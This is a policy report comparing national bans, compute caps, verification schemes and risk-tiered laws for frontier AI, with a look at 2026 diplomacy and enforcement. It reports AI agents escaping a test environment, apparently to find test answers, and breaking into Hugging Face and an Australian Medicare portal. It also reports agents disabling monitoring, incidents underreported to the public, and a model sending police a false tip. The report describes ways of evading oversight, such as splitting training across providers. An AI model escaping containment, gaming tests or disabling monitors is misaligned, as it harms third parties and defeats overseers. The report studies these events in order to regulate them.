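Electricity use also helps inspectors find data centres. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach two possible limits if each chip completed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
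|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

The lower a government caps the computing used to train AI, the smaller the clusters of chips it has to find. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 12,000 American homes, so the local power company would know about it. A cluster of 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a small factory. It would need eight years to reach the computing threshold in California's SB 53, but only a month to reach one a hundred times lower.

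The United States briefly collected some of this information. President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips could do at their theoretical maximum. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Cloud companies know who rents their chips and how many each customer uses, which is why the British bill would put the largest of these companies on a register. A developer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among several providers. This used to be impractical, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. But in 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo, which trained a small language model about as well as standard training does, with 500 times less communication between groups of chips. Regulators might therefore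 have to combine the records of many providers to notice a single large run.

Employees can report things that electricity meters can't detect, such as what a training run is for. Suppose 200 people know about an illegal project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%. Automated research would therefore make illegal projects harder to discover, in addition to speeding them up.

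Better training methods would be very difficult to monitor. A discovery that cuts the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds may fit on one page, and a register of chips would not record it.

Copied models are hard to trace. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to run it. Inspectors who are good at finding large training runs could easily miss a stolen model that is already in use.

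### What risk-tiered laws need

Enforcing a risk-tiered law mostly means checking what known companies say about their own models. Inspectors need documents, test results, interviews with staff and sometimes access to the model itself. The EU and the American states can already demand some of these.

Checking companies' research speed takes fewer people than searching for hidden clusters, but they need more expertise. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took one person's work for about 28 weeks. Doing the same at five companies four times a year would take about 550 weeks, or roughly 12 full-time staff. Access is a harder problem than staffing. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily but still redacted much of the most useful evidence, so a regulator would need the legal power to see such material and enough knowledge to notice when something was missing.

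Risk-tiered laws can also reach foreign companies without a treaty. A Chinese or American developer that wants European customers has to give the European Commission the documents it asks for or risk losing the market. This threat has little effect on a developer that sells nothing in Europe or keeps its best model for internal use. A limit on development has to cover those developers too, including companies that regulators don't know about.

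### The fear of losing to a rival

The most common objection to a national limit is that it would let other countries take the lead. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump gave a similar reason in September for his reluctance to add safeguards (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States.

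The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep improving at the same pace whatever the Americans do. The United States could pause for up to eight months before China caught up. It might have longer if Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models, since a pause would leave them with nothing new to copy. But if spies stole the best American model, the lead could vanish even without a pause.

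One answer is a conditional commitment, in which a country passes a limit now that takes effect only when its main rivals adopt the same one. The country would lose nothing if they refused, and they would know that adopting the limit would bind the first country too. But the conditions may be too hard to meet. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not. An AI limit could be easier to bring into force if it required agreement only from the few countries with frontier developers, above all the United States and China.

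Export controls can protect the American lead without China's consent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A larger lead could give American companies more time for safety work, but the export rules don't require them to slow down, so they may use that time to get further ahead.

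Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. The restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, though he thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind.

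Export controls can also get in the way of an agreement. American officials kept them out of their September proposal for an incident alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The November restrictions came days before Trump met President Xi Jinping, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the restrictions could strain the two countries' improved relations. But the United States could also use the controls in negotiations by offering to relax them if China accepted inspections.

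A verified agreement deals with the objection most directly, because each side can see that the other has stopped. How good the inspections must be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if others catch it in time, and that the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

To deter a government that would gain as much from breaking the limits undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors have to catch more than half of all attempts. If the gain is nine times the loss, they have to catch more than 90%. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would see an enormous gain, so inspections would have to be close to perfect. Much weaker inspections would be enough for a government that thought superintelligence would escape its control, because it would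 see little gain.

### A draft treaty with a compute cap

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would:

- ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP
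- require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them
- require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor
- ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify

People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be much smaller unless the coalition raised the cap. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate, about a twentieth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

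The low cap is meant to leave a margin for error. Sixteen hidden H100s would take five years to reach it, and someone cheating with a few hundred would still be far from the largest training runs. The margin shrinks as training methods improve, so the draft also restricts research. This is probably its weakest part, because inspectors can count chips, but to enforce research restrictions they would have to monitor what scientists work on and publish. In the United States, the restrictions would also face a First Amendment challenge.

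The draft also allows members to act against any country, inside or outside the treaty, that seems to be building superintelligence. They could use cyberattacks, seize chips or, in the extreme case, destroy data centres by force. If the target had nuclear weapons, this could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. Without a threat like this, though, a country could refuse to join and keep building.

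MIRI's researchers thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

### Which checks already work

Some methods need no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Satellites can photograph large data centres and detect their heat, while customs records and intelligence sources can help track chips. These methods can reveal that a data centre exists, but not what its computers are doing.

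Software could also help to verify where chips are. In 2025, Nvidia developed software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it exchanges messages with a server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server sending a message, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away. Customers could choose whether to install the software, so smugglers would leave it off.

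It is harder to tell whether a known data centre is training a forbidden model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is an AI model). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain how it had trained each model they found. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to check the explanation. This would work only if the developer couldn't tamper with the records.

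Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could answer customers' questions but the groups couldn't easily work together on a large training run. Reinforcement learning has made this less reliable, because a model trained this way spends much of its training time producing answers for the developer to score. That work resembles serving customers and needs less communication between chips than other training does.

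In 2025, researchers led by Mauricio Baker at RAND described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews and whistleblower programmes. They concluded that governments could eventually do this, but that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Chips already in use are a particular problem, since replacing them with more secure ones would take years.

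Governments could agree today on chip counts, visits to declared data centres and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would make a huge secret project risky. But they would not yet let one country prove to another, without exposing commercial or military secrets, that every large data centre was obeying the rules.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not done so. It calls for "clear and verifiable" red lines but doesn't specify what they should be. That made it easy for people with different views to sign, but left the hardest part of the negotiation to governments.

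At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He asked for shared ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses. Such a framework could be useful, but it would be closer to risk-based regulation than to a cap or a ban. The summit's final statement mostly concerned investment in poorer countries, whose governments want access to computing power as well as protection from AI's dangers.

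A smaller group went further in September, when the leaders of over 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists compulsory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution among their proposals. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China supported the call. An agreement without the two countries would leave out nearly all the leading developers, though European countries could use it to coordinate their own rules.

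Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" attempts to control AI globally. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he accepted that the technology had "some bad elements" but said he would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" it (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)) but also urged countries to adopt it more widely. China sounds more willing to cooperate than the United States, but it has not offered to limit its own training runs.

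The United States and China have taken some small steps together. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese one calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Bessent expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release.

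Neither government had publicly explained by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it can't verify that either side is keeping to a limit, because each government decides what to report. Even so, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Shared testing methods would also be useful to any future inspectors.

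China is also planning more domestic AI rules. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public certain generative AI services, though the assessments focus heavily on political and other forbidden content. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Strict Chinese rules would weaken the argument that American limits only help China, but foreign governments would still want to check that China enforced its rules on its military and leading companies.

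OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised to have ways to shut their systems down. The French safety group CeSIA, one of the organisers of the red lines campaign, said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. Events since then partly support this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel studied the incident, and the Security Council scheduled a session on AI at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were due to speak. The incident brought AI safety to the top of the diplomatic agenda within weeks but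 did not produce a binding rule, though a worse incident might if it left governments able to respond.

### The slow talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have had much longer to agree on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Informal talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Formal talks followed in 2017, but there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

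Many countries want both fixed limits and graded duties, so the choice between them is not the main disagreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed such a combination in 2021. It would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons designed to attack people. For all others, it would restrict the targets, area and duration, and require human supervision. A drone that hunted individual soldiers would be illegal, while a ship's defence against incoming missiles could remain in use under these restrictions.

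The talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further discussions, but the resolution isn't binding, and one of the three opponents was Russia, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to start at a review conference in November (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)). Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as countries did to ban landmines in 1997, but the major military powers might not join.

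Trump and Xi reached a narrower understanding at their November meeting. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. That wording would allow a general to approve an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

Limits on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify. A drone with a human operator can look identical to one that acts alone, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. A cap on AI training would be easier to check, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and enough electricity to run them.

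## How do the two approaches compare in practice?

No country has a ban on superintelligence in force, so there is no record to compare with that of risk-based regulation. But the EU AI Act contains both bans and graded duties, so it is possible to compare how quickly each took effect and how officials have used it. The AI incidents of 2026 are also a test of existing laws, because we can ask whether a stricter limit would have prevented them. For bills that have not passed, the best available method is to apply each set of rules to the same hypothetical model.

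### A ban that took four months

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to make the AI Act easier for businesses. In early 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) recounts how global outrage led European legislators to add a ban on "nudification" apps. They reached a political agreement by 7 May. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the final text came out on 24 July, nine days before the first major high-risk duties were due to apply, and entered into force on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December, less than a year after the scandal.

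The same package postponed the high-risk duties, so bans look much quicker:

| Part of the AI Act | In force | Applies from | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | 12 months |
| Nudification ban | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months |
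| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 months |

Part of the reason is that graded duties need more preparation than bans. A ban can simply describe what is forbidden, but a company that sells hiring software has to know how good its data must be and what its logs must record. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators postponed the high-risk duties so that technical standards and other guidance would be ready first.

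The nudification ban is less simple than that, however, because it also covers image generators without reasonable safeguards. Regulators must judge which safeguards are reasonable, and the Commission's guidelines on this are still a draft. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began to apply. Legislators therefore accepted the same kind of uncertainty in the ban that they had treated as a reason to delay the high-risk duties.

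They could do this because the ban was narrow and popular. Few companies wanted to defend nudification apps in public, and makers of ordinary image generators lose little by blocking such pictures. A ban on automated AI research would forbid something the leading developers already depend on, so they would contest its wording in detail. The nudification ban is good evidence that a legislature can quickly forbid an unpopular product, but weak evidence that it could do the same for a valuable one. It does suggest that legislators can pass a ban before detailed technical standards exist if they are willing to leave the difficult cases to regulators and courts.

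### Few fines and a small office

A ban can apply long before anyone enforces it. The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, but penalties for breaking them started only that August, and many countries were slow to set up the authorities that would impose them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on the delay. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

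No authority appears to have announced a fine under the prohibitions so far. This may be because companies have dropped the forbidden practices, which would mean the bans are working well, or because nobody is looking for violations. It is hard to tell which, since there is no public count of products that companies withdrew or changed in response.

Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began later but has been more visible. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser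 to support model testing. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet either.

The difference probably comes more from who enforces the rules than from the kind of rule. One central office supervises a few developers of general-purpose models, while the prohibitions cover thousands of companies and depend heavily on national authorities. A ban on superintelligence would also apply to only a few developers, so in this respect it would be easier to supervise than the existing bans.

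The central office is small, though. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Quarterly checks of research speed at five companies, like METR's at Anthropic, would occupy about a third of them, not counting any work to test models for dangerous abilities.

California's SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the state does not seem to have collected a penalty under it. The law's supporters might not count this as a failure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have also taken up the idea of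 published safety frameworks, according to CSIS.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 have mostly supported this prediction.

### What compliance costs

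Most estimates of compliance costs predate the rules they describe. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected the high-risk requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical system worth €170,000. It expected checking compliance to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published a much higher estimate, that a small business could have to spend up to €400,000 on a high-risk system. Most of this was the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it makes its products. The researchers behind the Commission's figures replied that many companies already have one. Both sides were forecasting, and nobody can check their figures yet because the high-risk duties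 still don't apply.

There seems to be no comparable public estimate for frontier developers, but their compliance costs are likely to be small relative to their turnover. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion that employed 50 compliance staff at $500,000 each would spend $25 million a year, or about 0.1% of its turnover. The main burden of a binding limit would be delay, which could be far more expensive than compliance staff.

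### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the State of California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

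SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The state said that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a critical safety incident is a loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its files that results in death or injury, or any harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

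A model's deception of its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The state evidently read this condition narrowly, even though hundreds of agents escaping from a test to attack another company might seem to meet it. A law that depends on such a vague phrase will often allow a narrow reading.

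The European rules applied more clearly. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack under the AI Act, but warns that similar future incidents may not be reportable. The Act's exclusion of models still in research could be one gap. It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the attack in time. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, as 高 reports. If he was right, the reporting rule did not work as intended. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, 12 days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers, so even a clear breach would have been hard to punish.

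California then turned to older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry obeyed California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. A nonprofit had already sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

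The state's investigation uncovered information that had not come out under the reporting rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the case yet.

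The civil penalties could be quite small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of them, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum. SB 53 has much higher penalties, but they apply only if the law covers the incident. The more important request is for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. A judge could therefore impose a binding limit on one company under laws that aren't specific to AI, but only after an attack and a lawsuit.

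### Which limit would have stopped the attack?

Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out during a test. California's vetoed SB 1047 might have helped a little, but its kill switch would have been useful only after somebody noticed what the agents were doing, and the attack lasted more than two days. Pho reports that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, now thinks Governor Newsom should have signed it.

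The American bill to ban superintelligence would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had obeyed it, because the bill forbids anyone to develop a system that can hack into computers. But it would also have prevented defenders from using such systems to find flaws in their own software. A much narrower limit could have dealt with the same danger. Legislators could forbid developers to test an agent's hacking skills until an independent inspector has confirmed that the agent can't reach the internet. The inspection would matter as much as the prohibition, because OpenAI already believed that its test environment was isolated.

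OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to an August report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### A late warning and a false tip

In June, an OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

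Australia had no law on frontier AI that required OpenAI to warn anyone. Its privacy law makes organisations report serious data breaches, but this duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data, and the government could not report a breach it didn't know about. The Californian and European reporting rules would not have filled the gap either, because neither is designed to warn a victim in another country. California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack, and the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. European reports go to the AI Office.

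As with Hugging Face, a ban on agents that can break into computers would have prevented the intrusion. The three-month silence would have been easier to prevent. A law could require any developer that discovers its agent in someone else's system to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours. This fixed rule would apply whatever the developer thought of the risk, and it would not slow down research. But it would also give developers a reason to avoid looking for such intrusions, so the law would also have to require them to monitor their agents.

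Anthropic's case was much less serious. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

No frontier AI law seems to have required Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody was injured, and Haiku is its line of small, cheap models, so a law with a high compute threshold might not cover it. People who knowingly give the police false information can face criminal charges, but that offence doesn't fit a company whose model unexpectedly did so.

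A ban on superintelligence would address this problem very poorly. The American bill's clause on deceiving humans, read literally, might make Haiku illegal because of a message that ended up in a spam folder. Proportionate duties, such as keeping logs and monitoring what agents do on real websites, suit the problem much better.

Regulators also have to decide how many small incidents they want reported. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one count of tens of thousands of cases of misbehaviour across the leading developers. If the EU's 36 evaluators received 20,000 reports a year, each would have to handle about 2.5 every working day, leaving no time for anything else. SB 53 avoids this by setting its threshold so high that it missed the Hugging Face incident. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious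 incidents, and they treat how to sort reports as one of the state's main choices. A sensible threshold would probably include any break-in by an agent to an outsider's system, even if no one is hurt.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work without a legal order. On 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

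These pauses were quick and had a clear purpose. A regulator would have struggled to act as fast, because it would first have had to learn that the model was online. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order before a hearing, but the hearing and decision could take 40 days, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

Eleven days can still be expensive. If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and leaves them idle for that long, it wastes:

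100,000 × $2 × 24 × 11 ≈ $53 million

That is about twice the yearly compliance budget in the earlier example. A company might accept such a loss once or twice, but a six-month pause would cost nearly $900 million in idle chips alone, and its competitors could use the time to overtake it.

OpenAI was under some legal pressure, since California announced its investigation in the same month that the second pause began. Even so, the company decided what to stop and when it was safe to restart, without needing outside approval. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so its problems with control went beyond the model that had prompted the pause. A law could have required an outside inspection before the restart, and could have required other developers with the same weakness to fix it too.

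### One model under six sets of rules

Imagine an American company with a turnover of $20 billion that sells its models in Europe and employs researchers in London. It trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using 100,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second:

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10²⁴ operations a day

(3 × 10²⁶) ÷ (3.46 × 10²⁴) ≈ 87 days

On day 100, tests show that the model can do much of the company's AI research on its own. The company wants to use it immediately to build a successor and plans to start selling it on day 160.

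The model passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3. The company must notify the Commission by day 17 at the latest, but its deadline is earlier because it would know in advance that the run would be that large. It must then evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risk. The Commission can also test the model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the company doesn't need approval to release the model, so sales begin on day 160 unless officials have already found a serious problem. If officials later have the model withdrawn, European customers lose it, but the company can still use it in America to build the successor.

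California's SB 53 applies from day 29, when the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP. The company must follow its own published framework and publish a report when it releases the model. It must also send the state a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop automated research if the framework permits it.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would make the company wait for approval before releasing the model. If the review started on day 160 and took 90 days, sales would begin on day 250. But the requirement covers release, so the company could apparently use the model internally from day 100. That would give it 150 days of automated research before sales began. A licence for release could therefore lengthen the period in which only the developer benefits from its best model. The SAFE AI Act draft would close this gap by having government testers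 examine the model before internal use. The draft could also require people to supervise the research.

The American ban would stop the company much earlier. During the bill's pause on advanced AI, the training run would become illegal on day 3. After the pause, the company could get a charter and have its plans approved, but it would still break the law once the model could automate AI research. That might happen on day 60, but the company would not find out until its tests on day 100, when it would already have possessed an illegal system for 40 days.

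The British ban could apply to this company if the London office did a substantial part of the work and the home secretary had made the necessary regulations. The company would then commit an offence from the start if it set out to build a model that could do research with material autonomy. If the model gained that ability unexpectedly, the company could still use it lawfully as long as a person approved each stage of the research.

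| Law or bill | Who decides | When | What can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, unless the Commission intervenes | Before release, or once officials have evidence of a serious risk | Sales in Europe |
| SB 53 | The company | Before internal use and before release | Nothing directly, though the state can seek penalties |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Before release on day 160 | Release |
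| SAFE AI Act draft | The secretary of commerce, advised by government testers | Before internal use on day 100 | Internal use and release |
| American ban | Congress, in advance | Day 3 during the pause, or when the ability appears | Training, possession, internal use and release |
| British ban | Parliament, in advance, with details from the home secretary | From the start, if the company intends to automate research | Autonomous research and work towards it |

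If the model is harmless, the company loses very little under the two laws in force, 90 days of sales under the MONITOR Act, and the whole model under the American ban. If the danger is that the model will build an uncontrollable successor, a decision on day 160 may come too late. Only the SAFE AI Act draft and the two bans would give anyone a clear legal basis to act by day 100.

The result changes if better methods let the company reach the same ability with only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU would not presume that the model posed systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it, and SB 53 would not apply. The American pause would not cover the run, but both bans still could, because their rules on automated research depend on what a system can do or how people use it. But officials would first have to discover the project, and a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish the training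 in 23 days.
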